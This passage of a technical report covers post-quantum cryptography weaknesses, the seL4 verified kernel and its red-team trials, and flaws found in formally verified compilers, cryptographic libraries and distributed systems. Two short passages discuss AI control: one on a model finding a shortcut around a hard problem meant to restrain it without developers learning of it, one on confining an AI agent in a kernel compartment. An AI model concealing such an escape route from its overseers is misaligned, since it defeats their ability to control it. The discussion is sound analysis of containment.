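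The way the standards scale also limits the damage. Every version of ML-KEM keeps n at 256, and the stronger versions add blocks, going from two by two in the smallest to four by four in the largest. Adding blocks raises k, which is in the exponent of the attack's running time, so the attack takes much longer against the stronger versions. The speedup would do more harm if a designer enlarged the blocks instead. In the table, going from n = 256 to n = 1,024 raises the exponential running time from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, but the quasi-polynomial running time only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it is an open question whether improvements will ever make it practical against blocks of 256.

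Confidence in unstructured lattices rose at the same time. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the same collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured systems, and CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence that they are secure. The failure to find better attacks is more convincing because Anthropic's model had just succeeded against a related problem. It would be more convincing still if outsiders knew how hard the model had tried, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

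### Weaknesses that nobody has described

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said this was because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

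The timing confused people, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to the lattice papers. But the next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was separate, new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

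On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. They wrote that the flaws "have always existed" and that the companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They did not identify the algorithms, describe the methods, estimate the resources an attack would require or say exactly when they found the flaws.

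Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), like Schneier, pointed to elliptic curves. He concluded that elliptic-curve systems with 256-bit keys, which protect most web connections, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He noted that the NSA had told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, and had not listed RSA. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no progress in building quantum ones.

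Hurst was less confident about what the same list showed, because NSA guidance from 2025 had already preferred RSA and the larger of these curves, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The evidence suggests that elliptic curves are affected, but it does not establish how badly, or whether RSA is safe.

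"No immediate threat" also does not mean that an attack is impossible. Valsorda suggests that one may be barely practical, so that only a few organizations could afford it for now. Whitehouse likewise expected it to remain "the domain of national security" and out of reach of criminals.

### Whether to pay for a safer problem

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) complains that cryptographers took an unnecessary risk. When NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022, he asked why it would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to have a clever shortcut. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. He now expects the field to fall back on generic lattices, although he agrees that the new attack poses no imminent danger.

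Browsers and messaging apps have adopted ML-KEM quickly, however, and Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. A slower system with larger keys would probably have spread less far by now, leaving more traffic protected only by RSA or elliptic curves. For that reason, CIRG still recommends moving to the current standards. But it partly agrees with Aaronson about the future, and urges NIST to standardize systems with different mathematical foundations "even at some cost in efficiency".

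The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, sees the new attacks as an opportunity. Cryptography gets stronger when people attack it, she argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), because designers learn which assumptions deserve trust. She wants companies to be careful about disclosing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. Her position is compatible with Aaronson's objection to relying on a problem with extra structure before enough people have attacked it.

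Goldwasser's argument works best when whoever finds a flaw reports it while the defender still has time to act. Anthropic shared its attack on HAWK with HAWK's designers in June, a month before publishing it. If a developer relied on a hard problem to restrain an AI model, and the model found a shortcut, the developer could not count on hearing about it.

### Preparing for a system to fail

Because any of these assumptions may turn out to be false, many systems now combine two. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix them into a single key. If the method of mixing is sound, an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long opposed hybrids, but Valsorda points out that its December advisory allows them, apparently because they are the quickest upgrade. The most common hybrid uses a 256-bit curve, so if Valsorda is right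 about those curves, it may soon be only as strong as its ML-KEM half. In response to the lattice attack, CIRG encouraged hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations, and advised users of the current standards to choose the highest security level their application can support.

The other preparation is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding everything around it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organizations to plan for it because cryptography is changing faster than they are used to. Replacing an algorithm in a hurry is also risky. Ryan advised people already using ML-KEM to do nothing about the lattice result, because a mistake while rushing to change keys was more likely to expose their data than the attack.

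Signatures are harder to replace than they look, because a computer that accepts both old and new signatures remains open to forgery until it stops accepting the old ones. Upgrading most of a network therefore does not protect it. Late replacement is worse for encrypted messages, because changing the algorithm cannot protect anything adversaries have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read once they have the means.

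## The seL4 kernel: a proof that covers every input

Some software has a firmer guarantee than public-key encryption, because engineers have proved that no input can make it violate its specification. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia finished verifying in July 2009.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It decides which program may use which memory and passes messages between programs. Nothing restricts the kernel, so an attacker who takes it over can read every password and encryption key on the machine and switch off any other protection. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb that every thousand lines contain one to three bugs, which implies many thousands of bugs in each system.

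seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what has to happen in privileged mode. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs. A program can use a block of memory or a message channel only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel manages and that lists what its holder may do. At the time of the proof, the kernel consisted of about 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

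### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel's behavior at three levels of detail. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next.

1. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what the kernel does without describing how. It lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, or none.
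2. The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, fixes the method. The scheduler goes through its queues from the highest priority down and picks the first program that is ready.
3. The C code carries out that method with pointers and arrays, which are fast but easy to get wrong.

One description refines another if it can do only what the other allows. The researchers proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

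Each proof works by matching steps. A relation R pairs each state s of the more detailed system with a state σ of the more abstract one. The researchers had to show that:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two systems start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. The model also lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as careless ones, including attacks nobody has thought of.

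Matching steps was easier than proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. Invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in the first proof. One invariant is that a reference to an object always leads to an object of the expected type, even after the kernel has deleted objects and reused their memory. The researchers proved more than 150 invariants, and for each one they had to show that no kernel operation could break it. They wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

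Verification uncovered far more flaws than testing had. Linking the two specifications led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which fixed bugs in the design. Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but the code checked for zero in one place. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

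### From a correct kernel to a secure one

A kernel can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reduced this risk by proving that the specification has certain security properties. One is integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission. Because the C code refines the specification, proving integrity for the simpler specification also proved it for the code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months.

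Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn another's data without permission, took more than five times as long. Refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any program, a scheduler that picks based on someone's secret still meets the specification, and other programs could learn the secret by watching which program runs. The researchers had to remove such free choices from the specification and update their earlier proofs. They also found leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The specification allowed these leaks, so they were not coding errors. Designers who want confidentiality have to configure seL4 to prevent them.

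The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. The researchers later built a tool to prove, one function at a time, that the compiled program behaves the same as the C code. It succeeded on every C function in the original proof when the compiler used a moderate level of optimization. At the higher level that developers normally use, it succeeded on 214 of 266 functions. Another approach is to prove the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did.

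### What is left for the attacker

Attackers of an ordinary kernel look for an input its programmers failed to anticipate, such as a message too long for the space set aside for it. That search cannot succeed against seL4's verified code as long as the proof's assumptions hold, however clever the attacker or fast their computers. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. The foundation maintains seL4 and has an interest in its reputation, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014.

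A proof rules out one kind of attack completely, whereas a longer key only makes one kind harder. All other attacks are as easy as before, so the attacker now has to find a false assumption or a flaw in unproved code. Both sides are then searching for bugs again, as in Anderson's example of the million-bug program, but in a much smaller area.

### Attacks on a helicopter and a quadcopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program on vehicles including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the helicopter's original version. The team gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers.

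Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which runs the camera and communicates with the ground. They first moved all the old software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. Next they split the software into compartments with limited communication between them. Finally they rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and mission management, as small, separate programs. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which the engineers thought attackers could break into.

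For the next round, the red team received all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full control of the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never touched the controls. seL4 confined the attackers to the camera's virtual machine. From there, they could only send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received.

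The program's research vehicle was a quadcopter with much the same design. In 2015 the team gave it a mission computer running seL4, with an untrusted copy of Linux for the red team to attack, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

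Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a theorem, because a better team or more time might have changed the result. But the trials also tested whether engineers with no background in formal proof could build a secure vehicle around the kernel, which the theorem did not cover. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft was informal.

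A developer could confine an AI agent in the same way, by giving it one compartment and a few narrow channels out. The kernel would restrict the agent to those channels, but it could not check whether the messages sent through them were honest. Someone would still have to check the agent's work, which is usually harder than checking data from a camera.

### Assumptions that have failed

The line between code covered by a proof and code trusted without one is called the verification boundary. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what lies outside it, and several of the items have caused trouble:

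- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as the formal model predicts. Klein and colleagues saw one development board produce interrupts that the model ruled out. Attackers can also cause faults deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows.
- **Assembly code and caches.** About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors handle entry to and exit from the kernel and control the hardware directly. The proof assumes that this code is correct and that managing the processor's caches never disturbs the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache operations on 32-bit Arm processors, which have the most complete set of proofs.
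- **Startup.** The proof begins once the kernel has loaded correctly, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of code. Developers have found small defects there.
- **Other devices.** Network cards and disk controllers can often write directly to memory, so a faulty driver could make one overwrite the kernel. Designers have to verify such drivers or block the device's access in some other way.

Part of the argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory also relies on human reasoning that Isabelle did not require to be complete. The foundation considers an error in Isabelle much less likely than one of the other assumptions failing.

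The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The foundation acknowledges that this assumption is false because the model omits timing. Programs share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time how long its data takes to reload. Slow loads show which parts of the cache the other program used, which can be enough to work out a secret key.

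Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, uses the same kind of leak. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can cause wrong predictions that handle secret data and then read the traces. The theorem remains true, as it does for the password program that stops at the first wrong letter. Researchers are working on "time protection", which would stop one program's activity from affecting another's timing. In June 2026, they were still removing obstacles to a proof (Sison, 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*).

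Other flaws appeared in configurations of the kernel that have no proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash that user programs could trigger on certain multicore Arm systems. The cause was a null pointer, an error that the proofs rule out in verified code. The foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in an unverified configuration for x86 processors, the type Intel makes. The bug had been present since version 4.0.0.

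In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced version 17.0.0 in *seL4 News*, after an audit of unverified configurations and of the unproved code in verified ones. Anthropic had reported a number of the issues the release fixed. The amount of code outside the proof matters more as AI makes bugs easier to find.

### What is proved on which processor

Each proof applies to a particular processor and group of settings. For each type of processor, the table shows the configuration with the most proofs. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the foundation's later announcements.

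| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled program matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announced, but not on the foundation's list |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast route for messages | No | No | No |

The RISC-V entry in the last column comes from microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a blog post by the seL4 team. Turning on extra features can leave a system with fewer proofs. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the configuration that supports virtual machines has only the first of the four proofs.

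All the proofs assume a single processor core, although most modern computers have several. Work on a multicore version is under way. In 2026 the verification company Proofcraft finished a proof for RISC-V that the C code meets its specification when seL4 limits how much processor time each task can use. Cars need this feature so that less important tasks cannot delay critical ones. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. The verification work exposed some of the bugs that version 16.0.0 fixed.

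### Why the proof was possible

seL4's small size mattered because, according to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long would take about 100 times the work. If engineers could divide it into ten independent parts, each the size of the original, they would need only about ten times the work. But the parts of a microkernel depend on one another too much to verify separately.

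The researchers also changed the design to make the proof easier. The kernel checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points while it works, so the proof does not have to cover an interrupt arriving between any two instructions. They moved decisions about allocating memory from the kernel to ordinary programs. The programmers also gave up some features of C, including "goto" statements, which jump to another place in the code. The kernel was still fast. By 2014 the verified version could send a message in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code.

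The specification also had to stay fairly stable. One simple new system call took a day to program and less than a week to re-verify. But a new way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5 percent of the code and broke many invariants, so re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. Neural networks have no comparable specification, and each round of training changes the network.

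seL4's history partly bears out Anderson's doubt that vendors would accept a small, secure core. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes", because it comes with no file system, no networking and almost no drivers, and he says that the expertise needed to build on it has held back its adoption. New operating systems built on seL4 are making this easier, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in production cars since 2024.

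### What it cost

The figures from Klein and colleagues show where the effort had gone by 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Verifying a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
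| Checking the compiled program | 2 |
| Describing and verifying system configurations | 2 |
| Total | 31.2 |

Proving the C code correct took five times as long as writing the kernel, even without counting the general tools. The researchers estimated that a similar team could build and verify a new kernel in 8 person-years, about twice what a kernel of that size would take with no special assurance. They put the cost of seL4 and its main proof at $362 per line of code, compared with the usual estimate of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high security standard by conventional methods.

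*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) surveys 32 verified systems in use and gives effort figures for 24. Only two took more than seL4's 31.2 person-years. The software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station took 250, and a British air traffic control system took more than 50. Fifteen of the 24 took three person-years or less, including mC2, a kernel of about 6,500 lines that took two person-years. The survey's list of systems dates from 2020 and 2021, before AI models could write long proofs, so similar projects may now take much less work.

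The survey's figures do not reliably show how much effort a proof takes per line of code, because the projects proved very different things. The table lists Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, at 105,000 lines and only 1.5 person-years. But Klein and colleagues report that the team working on Hyper-V abandoned its attempt at a full correctness proof and instead demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, simplified program.

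## Where flaws turn up in verified compilers and cryptographic libraries

Most of what outsiders know about the gaps in seL4's proofs comes from the project's own list of assumptions. By contrast, researchers have tried to break several other verified systems (a compiler, two cryptographic libraries, a compression program and three distributed systems) and have published counts of the flaws they found. Readers can use these counts to check whether proof removes flaws or only moves them elsewhere.

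### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave, so CompCert's developers used the proof checker Coq to prove their C compiler correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) summarizes the theorem. If CompCert finishes compiling a program, and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the assembly code has the same observable behavior as the source code. The theorem allows CompCert to stop with an error message instead of compiling a program.

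*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct output, so the researchers compiled it with several compilers, ran the results and looked for any output that differed from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code from some valid program.

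They found six bugs of this kind in CompCert, all in the front end, which reads the C text and had no proof at that time. In one, CompCert had to test whether −1 is at most some value that can only be 0 or 1. It treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and so got the wrong answer. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could emit an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, the separate program that turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the instruction, so neither bug silently produced a wrong program.

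CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing the new version, and it was the only one of the eleven compilers in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code bugs. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of all ten other compilers, where programs are rearranged to run faster, but found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its developers had proved correct. However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so they did not test the whole language.

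Later tests with Csmith found cases that CompCert's developers had forgotten, in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. A commenter from CompCert's side called them "nasty" in a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, who co-wrote Csmith. CompCert's theorem still allows them, because a compiler that stops has not produced wrong code.

Eleven years after the Csmith study, Monniaux and Boulmé listed everything that CompCert's proof assumes is correct. The list includes Coq itself, the assembler, the models of C and of each processor, and the tool that converts Coq code into a runnable program. It also includes CompCert's unproved last stage, which expands shorthand instructions and prints them as text. They knew of no bug in the verified parts, and most of the bugs on record were in that last stage. For example, a faulty test in a memory-copying routine made CompCert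 emit wrong code without warning on four types of processor. A variant of the compiler printed the rare instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result.

Some errors could cause harm only after a later change to the compiler. CompCert's descriptions of certain instructions left out registers (small storage slots in the processor) that those instructions overwrite. This apparently never produced wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added a common optimization and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed.

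Monniaux and Boulmé add that academics worry most about axioms and the tool that converts Coq code, but that they themselves know of no bug in either that affected CompCert. The actual bugs came from tedious code, and ordinary, systematic testing would have caught them.

Two proofs can also be incompatible. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, preferred checking an ordinary compiler's output to using CompCert, because CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's. He could not be certain that the two proofs give C the same meaning.

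### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library that it has advertised as formally verified, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key. The messaging app Signal relies on both. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) documents 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, 11 of them new. Nine of the 13 were in code without a proof, and four were in specifications or proofs.

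One of the nine involved nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same key. hpke-rs derived them from a 32-bit counter, which runs out after about 4.3 billion messages. At that point developers' test builds would stop, but the builds that users run would reset the counter to zero without warning. Depending on the cipher, a repeated nonce lets an attacker forge messages or read them. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, gives a one-line fix.

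Another flaw was at the boundary between verified and unverified code. libcrux's verified decryption routine correctly returns an error when it receives a forged message. The unverified code around it turned that error into a crash, so one such message could stop the whole program. The next line handled the error properly, but a programmer had disabled it.

The flaws in the specifications are harder to picture, and one of them needs some arithmetic. ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each and later scales them back up. Both steps divide and round to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do that is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder. Shrinking divides by 3,329, so the right number to add is 1,664. Scaling back divides by 2ᵈ, so the right number is half of 2ᵈ. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 in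 both places. With d = 1, scaling 0 back up should give 0:

- Correct: (0 × 3,329 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0, after dropping the remainder
- Cryspen's specification: (0 × 3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 2 = 832

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) states that the specification was wrong for every input at all five values of d the paper lists. At d = 11 the specification was actually right for about two-thirds of inputs, but being wrong for the other third makes it no better as a basis for proof.

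The library's code did the calculation correctly, so any attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed and revealed the mistake. But Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proof without checking it, so the mistake remained from August 2024 until Kobeissi read the file.

A third file contained a false proof that a function returning 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, only ever returns 0 or 1. Someone had apparently copied the line from the 1-bit version of the function. The project classed the file as slow to check and skipped slow files by default, and Kobeissi's company found no automated test that turned the checks on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the file as fully verified. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly supportive of Kobeissi, reports that 58.4 percent of deployed ML-KEM code has proofs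 that get checked.

None of this means libcrux computes ML-KEM wrongly. bshastry's *Cross Checking Post Quantum KEM, Part 2* reports about 181 million comparisons between five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, with no disagreements. The follow-up, *Part 3*, cautions that the inputs were mostly random and that the total does not measure how much of the code they reached.

### Cryspen's reply

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen, where he is chief research scientist. He wrote that libcrux is young and that some of its modules have no proof yet, which its documentation lists. He argued that verified code still needs testing and review because bugs keep appearing in the unproved parts around it. He had written one of these bugs himself. On some Arm processors, libcrux had to replace a missing instruction with ordinary code, and his replacement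 was wrong, so the same starting value produced different keys on different machines. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

Bhargavan's best evidence is an older library, HACL*, which he helped to write and which Firefox and Linux both use. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified source. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1 percent of the total, connect this code to particular platforms. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan doesn't say exactly how many, and he is describing his own project, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its bugs.

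Kobeissi's company responded to his claim about verified code by citing the two errors in the ML-KEM specification and the false proof. The other specification error left out a conversion step, which the code again performed correctly. Both sides can be right, because they use "verified code" differently. None of the three mistakes made the library give a wrong answer. But a customer who reads "verified" expects someone to have checked a proof against the right specification, and nobody had done that for these files.

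The two accounts conflict directly on one point, which is whether every change to Cryspen's code has to pass verification again before the company accepts it. Bhargavan wrote that it does. Kobeissi's company names the setting that skips the slow files and the places where it looked for an exception, and those details are more convincing than a general statement of policy.

Cryspen adopted several of Kobeissi's fixes, and its own advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), credits him with reporting two of the flaws first. Some of the flaws affected fewer users than their descriptions suggested. One was a missing check on a shared secret, which an attacker could force to be zero. According to RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret*, it affected people who ran hpke-rs with another supplier's cryptography, but not those who used libcrux. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, kept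 looking and counted 16 vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects in *The Verification Facade* (2026).

Kobeissi sorts the failures at the verification boundary into five types and finds the same types in Amazon's cryptographic library. He thinks Amazon manages them better because it documents them systematically, runs its proofs automatically and makes clear what the proofs cover. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a paper on Amazon's library, claims proofs for two algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, not for the whole library. The developers of mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code that Amazon uses, publish a long document on what their proofs assume and what could go wrong, and they ask readers to report any risk they have missed. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026) announces a talk about a case where the mlkem-native project's chosen method missed a problem.

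### A compression program written and proved by AI

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib, and to prove it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, recounts a programmer's attempt in April 2026 to break a program verified in Lean. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because an AI agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. The agent, a version of Claude, then fuzzed the code, which means it fed the program huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. Over about 19 hours, its 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified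 code and two flaws outside it.

The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. An archive file of only 156 bytes can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 exceeds that limit, so the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them, which can overwrite whatever is stored next to them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this flaw. It was not in the kernel that checks proofs, though the kernel has had errors of its own.

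The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. If the size recorded in a file was several exabytes, the reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program first checks the recorded size against the file's actual size.

This is a weaker test of the theorems than one might expect from the number of runs. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in unproved code. The unproved archive reader crashed, but it did not itself corrupt memory either. The theorem about getting the original data back also does not establish very much on its own. A program that left its input unchanged would satisfy it, and the theorem does not cover damaged files or files from other software. The agents also proved other properties of the compression code, so lean-zip does not depend on that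 theorem alone.

### Servers that have to agree

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the same pattern in another kind of software. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly, because messages can get lost and machines can fail at any moment. The researchers found 16 bugs:

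- **Connecting code: 11.** Verdi's networking code assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. A request that arrived in pieces crashed the server.
- **Specifications: 2.** By changing seven lines, the researchers switched off IronFleet's protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification left this out and did not consider it a bug.
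- **Verification tools: 3.** IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's report after the first message, and so missed a second one saying that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because IronFleet came with an incompatible library. As a result, the tool approved any program at all, including one that asserted something false.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They then sampled a year of bug reports for four comparable systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the total bug counts, because the unverified systems are large products with many more features and users. Even the comparison of protocol bugs is uneven, since thousands of users have more chances to run into a bug than a few researchers do. The 12 bugs at least show that experienced programmers still get these protocols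 wrong.

The proof has to cover the code, not just the design. Raft, the protocol that Verdi runs, has a formal specification that many other programmers have used to write their own implementations. *Finding Bugs in Raft Implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing tools, describes bugs in those implementations and concludes that code written from such a specification is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions.

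### Whether proof removes flaws or moves them

The table sorts the 39 flaws from the four studies by cause, and its sorting differs from Kobeissi's. "False assumption" means that the processor, the memory or the language's runtime did not behave as the proof assumed.

| Cause | CompCert | libcrux and hpke-rs | lean-zip | Distributed systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code | 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 26 |
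| Wrong specification | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| False assumption | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Faulty tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Proof never run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The CompCert column leaves out crashes and the later bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé describe. Some flaws could go in more than one row. Two of the specification errors in libcrux lasted as long as they did because nobody ran the proof that would have exposed them. Fonseca and colleagues count the false assumption in the last column as a bug in connecting code. In that bug, a verified function in Verdi called itself once for every missing log entry, and it ran out of memory and crashed when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

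None of the 39 cases involved code with a completed, checked proof breaking its specification while the proof's assumptions held, which is what a sound checker guarantees. The more informative finding is that a third of the flaws were in the specifications, assumptions and tools that people rely on when they call something verified, rather than in ordinary unproved code.

CompCert provides the best evidence that proof removes flaws, because Csmith tested all eleven compilers in the same way. Bugs in the middle stages were common in the other ten compilers and absent from CompCert, and there is no sign that they reappeared elsewhere in CompCert. Its front-end bugs were of a kind that every compiler has, and they stopped turning up once the proof covered more of the front end. HACL* is consistent with this, because users would have found many times more bugs if its 135,000 lines of generated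 code had contained them as often as its 1,800 lines of connecting code.

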